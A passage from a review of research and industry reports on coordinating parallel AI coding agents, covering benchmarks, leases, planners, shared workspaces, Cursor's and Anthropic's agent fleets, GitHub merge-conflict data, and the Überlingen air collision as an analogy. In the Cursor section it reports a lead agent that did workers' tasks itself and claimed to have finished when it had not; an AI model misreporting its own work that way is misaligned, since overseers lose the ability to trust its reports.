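| With messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| With messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| With checkpoints and separate inboxes | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| With messages and the partner's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Four alternating turns | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |

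Nearly all of the drop from 62% to 16% came from combining the work. In separate tests of each agent's work, the unaware agents met request A 68% of the time and request B 92%. If those successes were independent, both agents would have succeeded in about 63% of pairs, almost exactly the single agent's rate. When the researchers let each agent run its own tests while it worked, each agent passed its tests 98% of the time, but the combined program passed only 38% of the time. A single agent with both sets of tests reached 98%.

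The result also held for models other than Claude. Mediratta and colleagues ran three open-weight models, each in two agent programs, on all 155 pairs. On average, success fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory tasks and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

### What awareness, messages and turn-taking recovered

Success on contradictory tasks rose from 16% to 26% when Claude's agents were told that a partner existed, but with only 50 tasks the difference could be chance. The open-weight models averaged 19% with or without the notice. Agents were told only that another agent was working on "a related requirement", so they had little basis for predicting what their partner would change.

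Messages produced small gains and raised costs. For Claude, only the version with checkpoints and separate inboxes did significantly better than the unaware agents on contradictory tasks, and it cost nearly twice as much. The open-weight models improved from 19% with awareness alone to 24% with messages and 27% with checkpoints, while separate inboxes made no real difference.

Claude reached 56%, close to the single agent's 62%, when each agent could see its partner's request as well as exchange messages. The researchers intended this version to distinguish the effect of missing information from the effect of using messages poorly. But its instructions also said that both requests had to be met after the merge, which the ordinary messaging instructions did not say, and it let an agent wait up to 90 seconds for a message. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a clearer goal or better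 timing.

Letting B start from A's finished code was the cheapest effective remedy. It reached 54% on contradictory tasks and cost about the same as having the agents work in parallel without contact. The open-weight models did as well this way as a single agent, at 60%. More turns raised the cost without reliably improving the result. The cost measure leaves out time, though. B cannot start until A has finished, and with a hundred agents the last would have to wait for the other 99.

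Turn-taking also fails when an agent misreads the code it inherits. In 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks, the next agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. Only 26% of the sequential runs with such an overwrite met both requests, compared with 55% of those without one. Mediratta and colleagues gave some agents the edit history, expecting them to preserve more if they could see who had made each change. Instead, overwrites were twice as common with the history (30% of hand-offs) as without it (15%). Agents with the history often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced them. Without it, they were sometimes more willing to treat the same code as existing behaviour and build on it.

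### Agreements that still ended in conflict

In 88% of contradictory conversations, Claude's agents in ParallACT discussed the code that both needed to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. By contrast, Khatua and colleagues had found many vague or inaccurate messages, but they tested older models and gave their agents different instructions.

Timing was a larger problem. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Agents had to run a command to check for messages, and mostly did so at the beginning and end of their work. Automatic delivery would fix that part of the problem, but CooperBench already delivered messages automatically, and messages did not raise success there.

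Even a timely agreement could fail. In 61% of the contradictory runs with a concrete agreement, the two programs still conflicted when merged, and only 19% of those runs passed. The agents might agree on one design and then both write it, with different variable names or a different order of lines, which Git registers as conflicting edits to the same place. In other pairs, each agent left it to its partner to combine the code, so neither did.

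Agents did better when they decided who would edit the disputed code. When they knew each other's requests, they assigned it an owner in 85% of contradictory conversations, and those runs passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Ownership may not explain all of this difference, because harder tasks may also be harder to divide. In 15% of these conversations, one agent did both jobs and the other withdrew, which works for two agents but gives up the benefit of having more than one.

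### How common are these failures?

The tasks in ParallACT and CooperBench were chosen because they need coordination, so their failure rates do not show how often ordinary requests clash. Xia and colleagues found 417 pairs of real changes in the history of Django, a widely used framework for building websites, in which both changes edited at least one of the same files. They had agents attempt both changes in each pair without seeing each other's work.

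The study counted a clash only when a test passed with each agent's code alone and failed when the two were combined. The researchers ran the same tests in every condition and reused exactly the same code in the merge, so differences between runs could not affect the result. An earlier version of their grading had run each agent's code only against its own tests, so it miscounted many cases where one agent's code broke the other's tests by itself as clashes. After the correction, only one of 834 runs showed a clash.

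By contrast, when the researchers deliberately changed a function that the other agent had to use, for example by renaming it, 105 of 108 runs failed after merging. Giving that agent an accurate description of the finished change rescued 89 of the 108. No agent had to write that description, notice that its partner needed it, or send it while the work was still changing.

The single clash among 834 runs probably understates how often changes clash. Other programmers had already reviewed the Django changes and may have made them compatible. The researchers also excluded pairs whose human-written solutions had textual conflicts, which removed about 36% of the candidates in a typical batch. Reviewed work may therefore contain few hidden clashes but still have many textual conflicts.

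### Leases and a record of finished work

Agents can also avoid clashes by using leases, which are locks that expire, to claim work before they start. An advisory lease is not enforced, so it relies on agents to respect it.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested leases in grite, a coordination system that Sarkar built. Groups of up to 32 simple scripted agents chose from a pool of tasks. The pool, the agents' rules and the random seeds stayed the same, and only the means of coordination changed. These were the results with 32 agents:

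| Means of coordination | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 2.33 |
| Leases | 64% | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Leases alone left most of the duplication because they stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but not one after the other. With the record of finished tasks, agents skipped anything already done, so zero duplication follows from the rules they were given. Language models might ignore a lease or misread the record. The tasks were also abstract units with no code to merge, so the experiment measures duplication but provides little evidence about whether two different changes would work together.

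CooperBench's rerun provides some evidence from language models. Removing the shared task list cut the number of tasks passed by about a third, although the list also helped the lead keep track of the work.

### Planning before anyone starts

A lease tells agents what is taken, but not how a partner's change will affect their own code. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, compared warnings given during the work with a plan made beforehand. The planner needs a list of the files each task will change and the parts of other tasks it depends on. It then:

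1. gives agents that work at the same time separate sets of files;
2. schedules tasks that need the same files for different times, or tells an agent to put its work elsewhere;
3. merges any change that others depend on before the work that uses it.

In the main test, one agent renamed an invoice field from "amount", in dollars, to "amountCents", in whole cents. Another agent wrote code to add up invoices. The two edits always merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs failed without coordination, as did all 15 in which the second agent received a warning that a teammate might be editing the file. All 15 runs with the plan succeeded. With the plan, GPT-5-Codex succeeded in five of five runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

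The plan worked better than the warning partly because it told the second agent exactly what the new field would be, whereas the warning was deliberately vague. Timing, detail, file assignments and merge order all changed together, and Muku acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate their effects. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that detail alone could account for much of the improvement, since an accurate description was also enough to fix most of their runs.

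In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.8, none of five agents edited a file that the plan had put off limits. But Muku wrote the lists of files and dependencies by hand. For agents with different owners, somebody would have to collect every request in advance and predict which files it would touch. Agents with contradictory requests would still have to take turns, because they need the same code, but a planner could limit the waiting to agents whose work overlaps.

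### A shared live workspace

Agents that work in a shared live workspace can see each other's changes as they happen. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) builds such a workspace on a conflict-free replicated data type, which combines simultaneous edits automatically so that every copy of a document ends up the same. The data type keeps every edit but does not check that the edits make sense together. If two agents write incompatible versions of a function, both end up in the file and the program breaks.

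AgentRoom therefore adds tools for claiming files, announcing progress and checking what others are doing. It refuses a claim if another agent already holds the file. In a small comparison, all seven runs with the claiming tool succeeded. In two other runs, agents announced their claims as ordinary text. One of these runs failed after two agents claimed the same work at the same time and neither noticed.

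Cho and Lee's main test was to build a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Unlike the ParallACT agents, all the agents had the same overall request. A language model graded the results from 0 to 1:

| Arrangement, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents in sequence: analyse, design, build | 0.33 | 6 |
| Two agents with separate copies, merged at the end | 0.46 | 12 |
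| One agent | 0.54 | 32 |
| Two agents in a live workspace | 0.58 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to collaborate | 0.59 | 7 |
| The same, with the claiming and messaging tools | 0.67 | 14 |

The arrangements with several agents all used the same amount of computing, and the single agent had the same time but half the computing. The clearest difference is between the full workspace and separate copies, but this is partly because the copies were merged crudely, with the later version of a file replacing the earlier one, so one agent's work could be lost. The gain from adding the claiming and messaging tools is less certain, because only seven runs had the instructions without the tools. The scores came mainly from a model's judgement, because agents wrote most of their own tests.

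Some of the benefit had little to do with avoiding clashes. Across all the tasks and models in the main analysis, agents wrote one short file and gave up in 31% of single-agent runs, compared with 5% of runs with two agents in the full workspace. A second agent may keep a project going when the first stops early.

The average score fell with each additional agent, from 0.67 with two agents to 0.55 with three and 0.49 with four. The number of messages grew faster than the number of agents, but Cho and Lee did not test whether the extra messages caused the decline. All the agents shared a single channel, and larger groups, such as the fleets of coding agents that Cursor runs, may need a different structure.

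## Evidence from systems in use

The coding experiments used at most four language models on the same program, while companies have used hundreds. Reports from these systems show what happens at that scale, including failures that no experimenter planned. However, companies choose what to publish, and their reports are weaker evidence about causes. When a company reorganises its agents, it often changes their instructions too, and it rarely keeps the old arrangement running for comparison.

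### Cursor's fleet of coding agents

Cursor sells software for programming with AI. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's attempts to have a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch.

At first the agents were equals. They shared a file that listed what each was doing, and an agent had to lock the file before claiming a task. Some agents held the lock too long, never released it or crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin), a later and fuller account, gives the figure as one to three and adds that more detailed instructions did not help.

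Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, which rejects outdated writes instead of making agents wait. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without the project progressing. Locks and version checks can prevent agents from duplicating work, but they don't encourage agents to take on difficult tasks.

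Cursor next separated planning from coding, which took several attempts. In one version, a lead agent had to plan, start other agents, review their code and merge it. It paused at random, did the work itself and reported that it had finished when it had not. In the final design, a planner divides the goal into tasks and can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which does the same for that part. Each worker completes one task in its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that requested it. Workers do not communicate with each other. Cursor also tried having one agent check and merge all the workers' code, but with hundreds of workers that agent became a bottleneck, and the workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

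This design ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. To reach that speed, Cursor had to tolerate errors. When every commit had to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole fleet, because many agents tried to fix it at once and overwrote each other's work. Cursor therefore gave up some safety to gain liveness, in the terms used for consensus protocols, by letting agents carry on in the expectation that another agent would soon fix the error. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and steady, without giving a number, and suggests a final repair pass before release.

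Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post with the same title as Cursor's, notes that the browser project was failing its own automated checks when Cursor announced it, and had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison got the browser running. It displayed Google's home page and Willison's site legibly, but with obvious glitches. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive, and quoted a Cursor engineer who "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak.

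The browser is good evidence that a very large group of agents can keep adding to one program for a week, but weaker evidence that the planners made this possible. Cursor rewrote its instructions as the project went on, and Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the models or the software that ran them. Neither account compares two arrangements on the same task with everything else unchanged.

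### Sixteen copies of Claude and a compiler

Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, also from early 2026, describes a team of 16 agents with no planner, which Carlini set to write a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim and the second agent had to choose another. The agents had no other direct way to communicate, although they kept shared notes on their progress.

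The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total. It can build Linux for three types of processor. The agents frequently ran into merge conflicts, but they resolved them.

Locks seem to have worked much better in Carlini's project than at Cursor. One likely reason is that each of Carlini's agents locked a single task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file. The project also began with hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing test and work on it alone.

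That advantage disappeared when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. In each test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files that the new compiler had handled. Different agents could therefore look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

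Dividing the problem differently solved this without extra messages between agents. But the solution relied on a finished compiler to supply correct answers, and most new projects have no such reference.

The compiler's output runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and the compiler still relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features often broke old ones, even though Carlini had added stricter automatic checks. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini does not report a run with a single agent on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the other 15 agents contributed.

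### Merge conflicts on GitHub

In public records, unlike company accounts, the companies do not select which cases appear. On the code-hosting site GitHub, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project can accept or reject. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) replayed the merges of 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. The rate ranged from about 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI Codex. Larger requests conflicted more often, with the rate rising from about 10% for those that changed around two lines to a third for those that changed between roughly 50 and 200.

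These figures do not measure how well agents coordinate with each other, because each request was merged with the project's main version, which people edit too. The dataset also leaves out every request that a project had accepted, because Git keeps no record of conflicts resolved before a merge. The rate for all ag
requests could therefore be quite different. There is also no comparable figure for human programmers. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an older study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted completed merges. They also cite a finding that conflicts explain only about 1% of rejected agent requests.

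Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, came closer to measuring coordination by merging agents' requests with each other. Among 33,596 requests in 2,807 projects, 79% were open at the same time as another agent request in the same project. The researchers tested one such pair from each of 747 projects and could replay 716:

| Pair of requests | Pairs replayed | Pairs with a conflict |
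|---|---|---|
| Both from the same product, such as two from Codex | 601 | 19.8% |
| From different products, such as Codex and Cursor | 115 | 41.7% |

Agents from different companies might conflict more because they organise code differently, as separately trained Hanabi players give hints differently. But the two rows come from different projects, and projects that use several products may be busier or keep requests open for longer. Mixed pairs also made up only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs.

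In about 42% of the conflicts, either one agent edited a file that the other deleted, or both created different files with the same name. Announcing which lines an agent plans to edit would not prevent these conflicts unless the agents also discussed the program's structure.

Both studies count only textual conflicts, so they miss changes that merge cleanly and then fail. Xia and colleagues found almost no such failures in code that people had already reviewed. They argue that measuring these failures properly will require records of what parallel agents wrote before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

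### Reading causes from logs

Logs of agents' conversations contain clues about why a group failed. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 logged runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 categories. Human experts developed the categories, and a language model then labelled most of the runs. The tasks came from benchmarks, so the logs show how working software behaves but not how often customers encounter each type of failure.

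| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop, disobeying the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for clarification |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

Only a third of the failures that Cemri and colleagues studied fall in the group that concerns relations between agents. The most common type in that group, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, could just as well happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3% of all failures. In CooperBench, by contrast, most of the failures that researchers examined involved a wrong expectation about a partner or a broken promise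 to one. The two studies use different categories and different systems. Several of the systems in Cemri and colleagues' study give agents fixed roles in advance, which leaves the agents less to negotiate.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes another implication of exact percentages, that each failure has one identifiable cause, because each agent's steps depend on what the others did. For example, one agent might give a vague instruction, a second might guess what it means instead of asking, and a third might approve the result without testing it. A better decision by any of the three could have prevented the failure, so careful readers may reasonably blame different steps. The paper's benchmark therefore keeps each reader's choice and the reasons for it.

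### How aircraft agree who climbs

Airliners have coordinated without a central controller for decades. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, civilian turbine-engined aircraft with more than 30 passengers have had to carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II in US airspace since 1994. Each unit tracks up to 30 aircraft within 14 nautical miles (26 km) and updates its calculations every second. If another aircraft may become a threat, the unit warns the pilots. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014) defines as guidance on how to change vertical speed to avoid a collision.

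Two aircraft on a collision course face the same problem as the robots in the corridor. One should climb and the other descend, because they may still collide if both do the same. When one aircraft's collision avoidance unit has chosen a direction, it sends its choice over a radio data link to the other aircraft's unit, which takes the opposite direction. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) explains that if both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower Mode S address, a number unique to each aircraft, is the master and controls the choice, so the other has to switch. Like the numbers on the philosophers' forks, the addresses distinguish agents that would otherwise reason identically.

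The system combines all three methods of coordination. Each unit predicts the other aircraft's path, sends a message about its choice and follows a rule that both manufacturers built in. The pilots still have to act on the result, and they may be receiving other instructions.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had working collision-avoidance units, and both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of Zurich. Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

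| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Unit warns of traffic | Unit warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; unit advises "climb" | Unit advises "descend" |
| 34 | | Crew starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | Unit advises a faster descent |
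| 13 | | Crew tells the controller that it is descending on an advisory |
| 8 | Unit advises a faster climb | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The copilot pointed out that the unit was advising them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller also said the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, although the copilot could see it on the left.

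Either plan could have kept the aircraft apart. They collided at 34,890 feet, so if the Tupolev had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Boeing had stayed level instead, the Tupolev would have passed below it by the same distance, although the controller had acted too late to guarantee the required separation. The aircraft collided because the two crews, like the British and French drivers, followed different plans. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan, and the Boeing's crew followed the units' plan.

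The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller had not noticed the danger in time, and the Tupolev's crew had descended against its advisory. The BFU also found systemic causes. The rules and instructions on collision avoidance, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) down to the manufacturer and the airlines, were incomplete and partly contradictory. The company that ran Zurich's air traffic control had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested.

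Flight recorders usually provide far better evidence than an agent's log, and the ground recordings are an independent record of the same seconds. But the investigation concerns only one accident, so it cannot show how often crews disobeyed advisories or how many collisions the system had prevented.

According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, EUROCONTROL holds that an advisory takes precedence over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground. In a letter from the year of the accident, ICAO (2002) drew attention to guidance that pilots must not manoeuvre against an advisory, especially when the other aircraft also has a unit. The other crew assumes that both will comply, so a pilot who flies the opposite way can do more harm than one who does nothing.

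Engineers also improved how the units respond when one crew disobeys. Flight Safety Foundation reports that version 7.1 of TCAS II can reverse its advice when one aircraft flies against its advisory and both end up climbing or both descending. The tie-break rule made this harder to design. EUROCONTROL found that an early proposal would have helped in only half the cases of one known fault, because the master controlled the direction. In the other half, the master was presumably the disobedient aircraft.

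The revision also dealt with an unclear message. The reference article *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed. The message was correct, but pilots misinterpreted it because the spoken words did not include the direction of the adjustment.

### Who is responsible for the shared rule

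Cursor and Carlini each controlled all the agents in their own projects. They could write the rule for claiming tasks and replace it when it failed, and they suffered most of the harm from its failures. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to agents with different owners.

Git can detect overlapping edits on GitHub, but it does not assign work. An agent's owner may not know that another person's agent is changing the same file. The project's maintainers then have to resolve the conflict or reject one of the pull requests, although they may have had no say in how either agent was built.

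In aviation, many organisations share the responsibility, and formal standards set out most of it. The reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* explains that ICAO standardises the equipment worldwide, using technical requirements from one American and one European standards body. Four manufacturers sell units, all with the same coordination logic, so units from rival makers can coordinate the first time they meet. Zero-shot coordination research aims for the same result without the kind of prior agreement on the task that aviation makes compulsory.

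At Überlingen, the units on both aircraft gave complementary advice, as the standard required. But the rules for people were incomplete, because no organisation had ensured that every crew and controller would agree on which to follow when a unit's advice conflicted with a controller's instruction. Some countries now send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, but the rules remain incomplete. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, ICAO has no provisions on how controllers should use these advisories.

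Shared responsibility also makes a rule slow to change. EUROCONTROL was analysing the reversal fault by 2004, but the standards bodies did not approve version 7.1 until 2008, according to *TCAS II version 7.1*. Cursor could redesign its whole fleet between runs because it did not need a competitor's agents to adopt the new rule.
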